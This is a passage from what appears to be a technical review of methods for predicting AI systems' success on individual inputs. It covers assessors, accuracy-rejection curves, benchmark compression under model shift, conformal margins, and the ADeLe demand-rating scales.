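On four of the seven splits, the 100-question assessor did worse than at least one of two simpler methods, one that learned only from the new model's 100 results and one that used only the earlier models' pooled results. The researchers conclude that their assessor probably overfitted to the kinds of question in its training data.

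They also suggest that language models' randomness may limit how well anyone can predict them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they set the models to give nearly the same answer every time.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how many inputs the system can safely handle, which AUROC does not. To draw the curve, the evaluator chooses a threshold, rejects every input whose predicted chance of success is below it, and measures the system's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this with higher thresholds shows how accuracy changes with the share of inputs rejected.

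The predictably valid region is the largest share of inputs the user can accept while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen level. The table shows both ideas for the steps example, using the test mix and the harder mix from the previous section.

| Problems accepted | Share of test mix | Accuracy | Share of harder mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 84% | 100% | 59% |
| Two and six steps | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
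| Two steps only | 70% | 95% | 20% | 95% |

For a required accuracy of 90 per cent, the predictably valid region covers 90 per cent of the test mix but only 20 per cent of the harder mix. The assessor is equally accurate on each kind of problem in both mixes. The region shrinks because the harder mix has fewer problems the system can solve reliably. A smaller region on a new benchmark therefore does not prove that the assessor has become worse.

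### PredictaBoard

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare pairs, each consisting of a language model and an assessor. They took published results for 41 language models and built 12 assessors for each, making 492 pairs. Each assessor converted a question's text into numbers in one of four ways and fed them to one of three standard classifiers.

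The researchers trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that has 11,383 questions in this collection. They tested the assessors on other MMLU-Pro questions and on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The table shows the largest share of questions that any pair could accept.

| Required accuracy | MMLU-Pro (familiar) | BIG-Bench Hard (unfamiliar) |
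|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.8% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 0% |

The figures of 22 and 4 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy come from different language models. Three versions of GPT-4o had results only for MMLU-Pro, and pairs that included them took the top five places at 90 per cent accuracy. Pairs with other models could accept at most about 12 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions, so a fairer comparison is about 12 per cent at most against 4 per cent. Part of that difference may come from how hard each benchmark was for the models.

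In another respect, the figures are optimistic, because the best threshold for each benchmark was chosen using the results on that benchmark. A user with new inputs would have to reuse a threshold from old ones, and accuracy on the accepted inputs could then fall below 90 per cent. The pairs that did best on BIG-Bench Hard also differed from those that did best on MMLU-Pro, so a user couldn't have picked them in advance.

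The assessors were simple baselines. Most had an AUROC near 0.5 even on familiar questions, and the best reached about 0.7. The results therefore show the limits of these particular assessors, and better ones might enlarge the region on both benchmarks. Pacchiardi and colleagues published the data so that other researchers could try to build better ones.

### New systems instead of new inputs

An assessor can also fail because the AI system it is assessing is unlike the ones in its training data. Much of the evidence comes from benchmark compression, in which an evaluator runs a new model on a small part of a benchmark and estimates its score on the whole. The simplest method averages the results on a random sample. Other methods use earlier models' results to choose the questions or to predict the new model's results on the remaining questions.

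*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on new models that differed from the earlier ones. The new models had higher scores, lower scores or both, came from other model families, or were more recent. Under all five shifts, the methods fitted to past results did worse than random sampling. Random sampling missed the full score by 1.95 points on average, compared with 2.19 for the best of the fitted methods and 22.07 for the worst.

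The shift was probably not the main cause of the largest errors. The worst method also missed by about 21 points on text benchmarks without any shift, perhaps because it had full results from only five earlier models. Ling and colleagues found that methods of this type improve with more data.

Their own method, BestRand, had the lowest error under every shift, averaging 1.69 points. It draws 128 random sets of questions and keeps the one on which five earlier models score closest to their averages on a larger sample. It then takes the plain average of the new model's results on that set, without using the earlier models' results to adjust it.

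*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) isolates the effect of the shift better, because it tests the same methods with and without it. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, giving each method a new model's results on 50 questions. When the new models were drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones, a simple regression had 37 per cent less error than the plain average of a random sample of questions. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods failed to beat that average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports the same result for methods fitted to weaker models and tested on the top 30 per cent.

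The exception in both studies was augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method related to prediction-powered inference that uses the random sample to correct its predictions. Bad predictions therefore do little harm, but the gain in precision is modest unless the predictions are good. If predicted and actual results have a correlation of 0.5, the method removes at most about a quarter of the variance, which narrows the margin of error by about 13 per cent.

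These studies changed the models and kept the questions the same, so they don't show how well an assessor would work on new inputs. They are useful to a buyer who wants to reuse an assessor when a better model comes out.

### Predictors that carried over better

Some predictors have done better on unfamiliar inputs. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also predicted success from a model's activations before it answered. They averaged the activations separately for trivia questions the model got right and those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two averages. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie in the direction of that difference.

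They compared this method with assessors that used only the question's text. They trained both on general trivia questions. The table gives the mean AUROC over six language models.

| Questions | From the text | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
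| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text-based assessors did slightly better on familiar questions, but the activation-based ones did better on four of the five unfamiliar sets. On simple sums, the text-based assessors ranked questions worse than chance. Neither method was much use on the word problems, which take several steps of reasoning.

Directions learned from narrow sets of questions, such as those about cities, didn't always carry over to other subjects. The direction learned from general trivia carried over best. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think a varied set contains fewer misleading patterns for a predictor to learn. An evaluator who can't see a model's activations can still train the assessor on many kinds of task.

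*Generalized Correctness Models* trained a predictor on MMLU and tested it on trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on the trivia questions. This predictor also uses the tested model's answer, so it has more information than an assessor and can't be used to decide in advance which questions to send to the model.

The predictor's probabilities carried over to trivia less well than its ranking did. Its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on trivia. The researchers adjusted the probabilities using results on 5 per cent of the trivia questions, which reduced the error to 0.031. This required about 700 graded answers, enough to measure the model's average accuracy to within about 3 points without any predictor. The adjustment is worth making if the user needs a probability for each answer.

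The evidence on routers is also mixed. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested two earlier routers on three unfamiliar tasks, where they averaged 44.6 and 52.5 per cent, well below the 64.5 per cent from always using the largest model. The paper's own router, BARP, reached 66.1 per cent. With only three tasks, its 1.6-point lead is weak evidence that BARP is better than always using the largest model, but it clearly did better than the earlier routers. Another approach is to describe each task by the abilities it requires, in the hope that these also predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks.

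### Remedies and their assumptions

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every shift, and their proof also applies to assessors. An evaluator can still reduce an assessor's errors on new inputs, but each way of doing so assumes something about those inputs.

An assessor can give a wider range of predictions for inputs far from its data. A Gaussian process does this automatically by assuming that inputs it treats as similar have similar success rates. Evaluators can also train several different predictors and check whether they agree. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses such disagreement to help judge which predicted benchmark scores are reliable. In the steps example, the curve and the tree agree at 10 steps but not at 20, which is a reason not to rely on either at 20. This check fails if all the predictors make the same mistake, as they would if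 the system began writing programs for long problems.

The user can also send unfamiliar inputs to a person instead of relying on the assessor. Suppose 30 per cent of a user's problems take 20 steps and the rest follow the test mix. If the system handles only the two- and six-step problems, it gets 63 per cent of the total and solves 90 per cent of those. People must then do the other 37 per cent, including some problems the system would have solved. This remedy assumes that the inputs on which the assessor fails look unfamiliar. They may not, since OODSelect found that the images least like the training data were often not the ones that reversed the ranking of models.

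Conformal prediction uses an assessor's past errors to set a margin of error for its next prediction. Suppose an assessor has predicted a system's average score on 39 tasks that were not in its training data. The evaluator sorts the 39 errors by size and uses the 36th smallest, say 12 points, as the margin. If the next task comes from the same source as the others, its score has at least a 90 per cent chance of being within 12 points of the prediction. This guarantee holds for any kind of assessor, though a poor one will have a wide margin.

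If the mix of tasks has changed, the evaluator can apply importance weights to the past tasks. The margin q is then the smallest number for which

(weight of past tasks with an error of at most q) ≥ 0.9 × (weight of all past tasks + weight of the new task)

Suppose tasks on unusual subjects make up a tenth of the past tasks but half of those in use. Each unusual task then has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, and each ordinary task has a weight of about 0.56. With 40 past tasks, four of them unusual, the weights add up to 40. A new unusual task raises the total to 45, and the margin would have to cover 90 per cent of that, or 40.5. This is more than the combined weight of the past tasks, so no margin is wide enough and the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent. With 80 past tasks, eight of them unusual, the margin has to cover 76.5 out of 80, so it must be at least as large as the largest error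 on the unusual tasks.

The guarantee assumes that the weights are correct and that the assessor's errors on each kind of task are as large in use as they were before. It holds on average across tasks, so the margin may be too narrow for some kinds and too wide for others.

More testing can replace some of these assumptions with data, and the assessor can help to decide what to test. The best inputs to test are those whose success rate is uncertain, which are not always those with a predicted rate near 0.5. At eight steps, the curve predicts 0.50 with an interval of 0.43 to 0.57, so the rate is fairly well known even though individual results are hard to predict. At 20 steps, the rate itself is uncertain because the two assessors give different predictions. The system has only a 4 per cent chance of failing ten 20-step problems in a row if the tree is right, and about a 2 per cent chance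 of solving even one of the ten if the curve is right. Ten tests will therefore usually rule out one of the two predictions.

This works only if the assessor's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. An evaluator who tests only the inputs the assessor is least certain about will miss the mistakes it makes confidently, so some of the tested inputs should be chosen at random. The random sample also gives a fair estimate of the average, unlike the inputs chosen for their uncertainty.

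Retraining the assessor on results from actual use keeps it up to date if someone grades those results correctly and future inputs resemble recent ones. But retraining can also preserve the assessor's old mistakes. Suppose a company rejects all ten-step problems because the assessor predicts that the system will fail, and an update then raises the system's success rate on them to 60 per cent. The company won't find out, because the system never attempts them. If the company receives 2,000 such problems a month and lets the system try a random one in 20, it will have 100 results, enough to measure the new rate to within about 10 percentage points.

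## Describing tasks by the abilities they demand

Many of the assessors that did poorly on new subjects had learned from the wording of questions, and wording that predicts failure in one subject may not predict it in another. An unfamiliar task may still combine familiar demands. For example, a question about an insurance claim and a puzzle about which animals fear which have few words in common, but both may require applying a rule that has an exception. An assessor given how much logic, reading and specialist knowledge each question requires could use results on the puzzle to predict results on the claim.

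No test can include every combination of demands, so this approach works only if each demand affects success in much the same way across most combinations.

### Performance and ability

Performance-oriented evaluation measures how often a system succeeds on a given set of tasks. Capability-oriented evaluation uses the results to estimate the system's abilities, then compares them with what a new task requires. In the steps example, the system averages 0.84 on the test mix and 0.59 on the harder mix, but its chance of solving an eight-step problem is 50 per cent on both. Describing the system's ability as "eight steps" therefore gives a measure that doesn't depend on how many easy problems the test contained.

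Item response theory also separates ability from difficulty, but it estimates both from the combined results of many systems, so adding a new generation of models to the analysis can change the estimates for the old ones.

To build a measurement layout, an expert specifies which abilities each task needs and how they combine. Bayesian inference then uses one system's results to estimate a range of likely values for each ability, and the same model gives the system's chance of success on a new task. Suppose a robot fails to reach an object that is far away and partly hidden. Poor navigation or poor vision could explain the failure, and the robot's results on distant visible objects and nearby hidden ones help to show which. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to measure navigation and visual abilities. The approach is hard to apply to thousands of varied questions because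 experts have to build the model and annotate every item.

### Eighteen scales and a language model as rater

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used a language model to do the annotation. Their group includes several of the researchers who developed assessors. They call their collection of rated test items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

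They first wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared before) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options scores 75.

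Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people independently rated a sample to check whether people understand the levels in the same way. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Under the index's usual formula, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level between ratings of the same item. The five then agreed on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86.

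To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by level and drop any item with a higher demand on another scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62 per cent of the 3,785 items that remained for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability was 4.3. If each of the 699 level-5 items appeared 500 times in the test, average accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3 because accuracy at each level would not change.

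The estimated ability can change if the items within a level change. A level-4 science question may also need level-4 logical reasoning, or none at all. A test with more questions that need both would lower accuracy at level 4, and therefore lower the estimated ability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection.

### From a question to a prediction

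Suppose a customer asks the company's assistant: "My policy excludes slow leaks unless the leak was hidden. A pipe inside a wall dripped for months, and the repair cost £900. I pay the first £250 of any claim. How much will I get?" The answer is £650. A person using the rubrics might rate the question like this.

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 3 | Logical reasoning; knowledge of applied sciences (which includes law and business) |
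| 2 | Verbal comprehension; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; atypicality |
| 1 | Attention; verbal expression; forming new concepts; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning; everyday knowledge; knowledge of formal sciences; volume |
| 0 | Understanding other minds; knowledge of natural sciences; knowledge of social sciences |

Unguessability is about 100, because the customer offers no options to choose from.

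Suppose a system has an ability of 4 on every scale except logical reasoning, where it has 2. The question demands level 3 on that scale, so the system will probably fail, and the company can see why. The company could choose a system that reasons better, or rewrite the policy to make the exception easier to follow.

ADeLe's main assessor uses a random forest to turn the ratings into a probability. A tree might sort the test items first by whether their logical reasoning rating is above 2 and then by whether the answer is easy to guess. If three trees put the leak question in groups where the system solved 30, 45 and 42 per cent of the items, the predicted probability of success is the average, 0.39.

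Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that needs no training beyond the ability estimates. With aᵢ for the ability on scale i, dᵢ for the demand and U for unguessability, it is

prediction = ((1/19) · [Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + ((100 − U)/100)^r])^(1/r)

The constant r sets how much the weakest scores count, and 0.25 gave the best ranking of items. For the leak question, the formula predicts 0.70. Raising the system's logical reasoning from 2 to 4 increases the prediction only to 0.73, because the other scales dilute the effect. For a question that can't be answered by guessing, the prediction can't exceed 0.81, however able the system is. The formula ranked items fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.757, but its calibration error was 0.106. The forest gives better probabilities because it can learn from results which demands matter most.

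### Results on new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested all the items on 15 language models, from OpenAI's early Babbage-002, which got 10 per cent right, to o1, which got 84 per cent. They trained a random forest for each model, using only that model's results.

They compared the forests with two kinds of assessor that work from a question's text. One used GloVe, a 2014 method that represents each word as a list of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model tested, whereas training a forest took four seconds once the items had ratings.

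The table gives AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets. The averages cover 15 models and give more weight to the more accurate ones. The *Nature* and preprint figures for the demand ratings differ by at most 0.002, and the table uses the *Nature* figures where they differ.

| Test items | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
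| From held-out tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From held-out benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success about as well as the fine-tuned model and were better calibrated. Their AUROC fell by 0.027 on held-out tasks and by 0.091 on held-out benchmarks, where the drop was about a quarter of their advantage over chance. On held-out benchmarks, the fine-tuned model lost over 40 per cent of its advantage and the GloVe word embeddings did slightly worse than chance, though newer embeddings might have done better.

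The averages obscure the demand ratings' weakness with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On held-out benchmarks, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.740 for the fine-tuned assessor. For o1, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704. Most of the best models today are reasoning models, so a buyer should expect results closer to o1's. The ratings were still much better calibrated than the assessor for o1, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095.

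A simpler rating did nearly as well on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a forest on that number alone. Its AUROC was 0.729 on familiar tasks, 0.11 below that of the full set of scales, and 0.699 on new benchmarks, 0.05 below. For the two largest of the four small reasoning models from DeepSeek, the single rating ranked items from new benchmarks at least as well as the full set did. But its average calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.090, more than twice that of the full set.

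Six of the 19 measures predicted performance almost as well as the full set, with an AUROC of 0.742 on held-out benchmarks. The six were logical reasoning, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, knowing what one knows, knowledge of formal sciences and unguessability. Zhou and colleagues warn against discarding the others, because the most useful measures differed between model families and might differ on new tasks.

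Predictions based only on atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks but 0.644 on held-out benchmarks. Much of what makes a model's success predictable on a familiar test therefore has little to do with the abilities the test is meant to measure.

### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. A benchmark's demand profile counts how many of its items fall at each level of each scale. A good test of logical reasoning would have items at many levels of that scale and require little of any other ability. The Civil Service Examination questions in the collection are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on almost every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of demands to distinguish a moderately able system from a very able one.

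For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also profiled 12 benchmarks that researchers have used to argue that language models can or cannot reason. The table describes seven of them.

| Benchmark | Demands on reasoning | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | Mostly level 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Low | Few |
| MATH500 | Mostly 2 to 3 | Mathematical knowledge |
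| GPQA (expert science questions) | Around 3 | Scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mostly 3 to 4 | Length and atypicality |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Mathematical knowledge, length and atypicality |

A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored close to 100 per cent on GSM8K, 61.8 per cent on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. These scores are consistent with each other if the model's reasoning ability lies between the levels that the two halves of OlymMATH demand. Someone who saw only one of the scores could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can't reason, depending on which one they saw.

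A test can be harder without requiring more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, but its items demand more specialist knowledge and slightly less reasoning than the full set. A company that chose a model for its GPQA Diamond score might get one with extensive chemistry knowledge, which would be of little use for questions about policy exceptions.

These conclusions depend on how the rubrics define reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues (2025), found that models fail at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there are enough pieces to move. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to volume, because extra pieces make a puzzle much longer without making each step harder. A critic could reply that completing a long procedure without a mistake is part of reasoning. Both could still agree that the models would fail on an equally long task at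 work.

A buyer can use profiles to compare a benchmark with their customers' questions before running any model. If most of the questions demand level 3 logical reasoning and few of the benchmark's items do, the benchmark's average is weak evidence of how well a model will answer those questions.

### Smaller tests

Items with nearly the same demands give overlapping information, so an evaluator can leave some of them out. For each item, Zhou and colleagues found the ten items with the most similar demand ratings. If these were very close, they marked the item as redundant, and they deleted 90 per cent of the redundant items at random. This cut the collection from 16,108 items to 6,179, and the ability profiles of the 15 models hardly changed. Average accuracy on the smaller set wouldn't match the original average, because the deletions changed the mix of items.

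*Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small subsets of existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 of the scales, and the 16 ratings serve as the item's embedding. The ratings depend on the questions themselves, whereas most methods in the previous section chose questions using earlier models' results. An evaluator can therefore rate a benchmark that no model has attempted, and the ratings don't go out of date when a new model makes an unusual pattern of errors. The chosen items may still miss a weakness that the scales don't describe, such as trouble with one language.

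### Old models and a low ceiling

The strongest model in the study, o1, is far less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, yet it often succeeded on level-5 items, and the collection has few harder ones. Some published abilities are therefore above 5, beyond the range of the ratings. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that every system's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they give this imaginary point half of the total weight. The estimated ability of a model that solves most level-5 items depends heavily on that assumption, and stronger models would require more extrapolation.

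Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scale to 10, with a second rubric for items now rated 5 or above, and adding harder questions. They expect this to improve predictions for strong models, which rarely fail and so give an assessor few failures to learn from.

### The range of the test items

All the items are text, and few involve social understanding, spatial reasoning or acting in several steps. Only about 300 could be used to measure the ability to model other minds, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution with that result. They say the rubrics don't fully cover navigation and leave out images, sound and robotics. They invite other researchers to add scales.

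The held-out benchmarks also resemble the others. At least six of the 20 are about time or dates, and another four come from admissions or civil service examinations. An assessor trained without TimeQA may still learn from TempReason and TimeDial. The loss could be larger than the average of 0.091 on a benchmark unlike any in the training data, such as one built from a company's own customer messages.

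Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic. They think most of the loss occurred because some benchmarks have combinations of demands that the training items lacked, and that better coverage could restore accuracy to its level on familiar tasks, but this hypothesis is unconfirmed. A buyer can check for gaps in coverage by rating the demands of a sample of the intended inputs and counting how many have close matches among the rated test items.

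### A language model as rater

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the models tested, so the same weakness could affect both its ratings and its results. If it didn't notice a trap in a question, it might rate the question as easy and then get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in the sample of items that people had also rated. The correlation between GPT-4o's disagreement with the human raters and its failures averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales, which suggests there is no general problem. With only about 50 items per scale, the check could have missed a moderate effect on any one of them.

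When they repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.739, almost the same as with GPT-4o. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.714. After they shuffled the answer options in 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed closely with its old ones, at 0.92 on the agreement index.

Individual ratings can still be far off. GPT-4o rated a biology question about the results of fertilisation 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human consensus was 0. Since there is no correct rating to compare with, Zhou and colleagues treat successful prediction as further evidence that the ratings are sound. They expect ratings to improve as language models do.

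### Failures on easy items

Language models sometimes solve university mathematics problems and then fail at basic arithmetic. An ability estimate allows for some failures on easy items. On a standard logistic curve, a system with an ability of 4 fails on about 5 per cent of level-1 items, but a user can't tell from the estimate which items those will be.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives two examples of questions that GPT-4o got wrong even though both GPT-4o and the human raters rated their highest demand at level 3. One is a geometry problem, and the other asks which post an Estonian politician held after serving as foreign minister. The passage supplied with the second question gives dates for his European Commission posts but not for his ministerial ones, so readers can't determine the answer from it. Some apparent failures on easy questions may therefore be due to faults in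 the test.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that in other cases several moderate demands may combine to make a question harder than any one of them would. A random forest can learn such combinations if the test contains enough examples. But it can't predict failures that depend on wording, because two phrasings of the same question would normally get the same ratings even if the system answers only one correctly.

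The levels may also be wrong for machines, because they are based on a rule of thumb about how many people could answer. In Humanity's First Exam, models did worst on the visual questions that people found easiest. If a rater gave those questions low levels, the levels would not explain why the models failed. New scales for vision would have to reflect what makes an image hard for a model as well as for a person.

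### Work since the first version

Later work has tried to base the levels on data instead of the rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes test questions that people have already answered and estimates what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly, using a language model to adjust for who took the test. It then converts that share into a level. The result therefore depends on the language model's adjustment.

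*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to jobs. Its levels range from demands most adults could meet to demands only a small minority could. The paper sets these levels by intuition and treats validation against human results as a separate question. Level 4 on one scale may not be as demanding as level 4 on another, whereas ADeLe's levels are meant to be comparable across scales.

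*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from abilities to propensities, a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways. An ability profile may show that a system can follow a company's rules, but not how often it will do so. One of ADeLe's secondary authors, who discloses that role in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, thinks the extension could help with safety testing.

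For agents, a rating of the opening request may miss the hardest part of the task, such as recovering from the agent's own mistakes. Ge and colleagues predicted coding agents' performance partly from a language model's ratings of the tasks, and their predictions still carried over to new benchmarks almost as well as ADeLe's did for text questions. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Ge and colleagues' results combine many agents.
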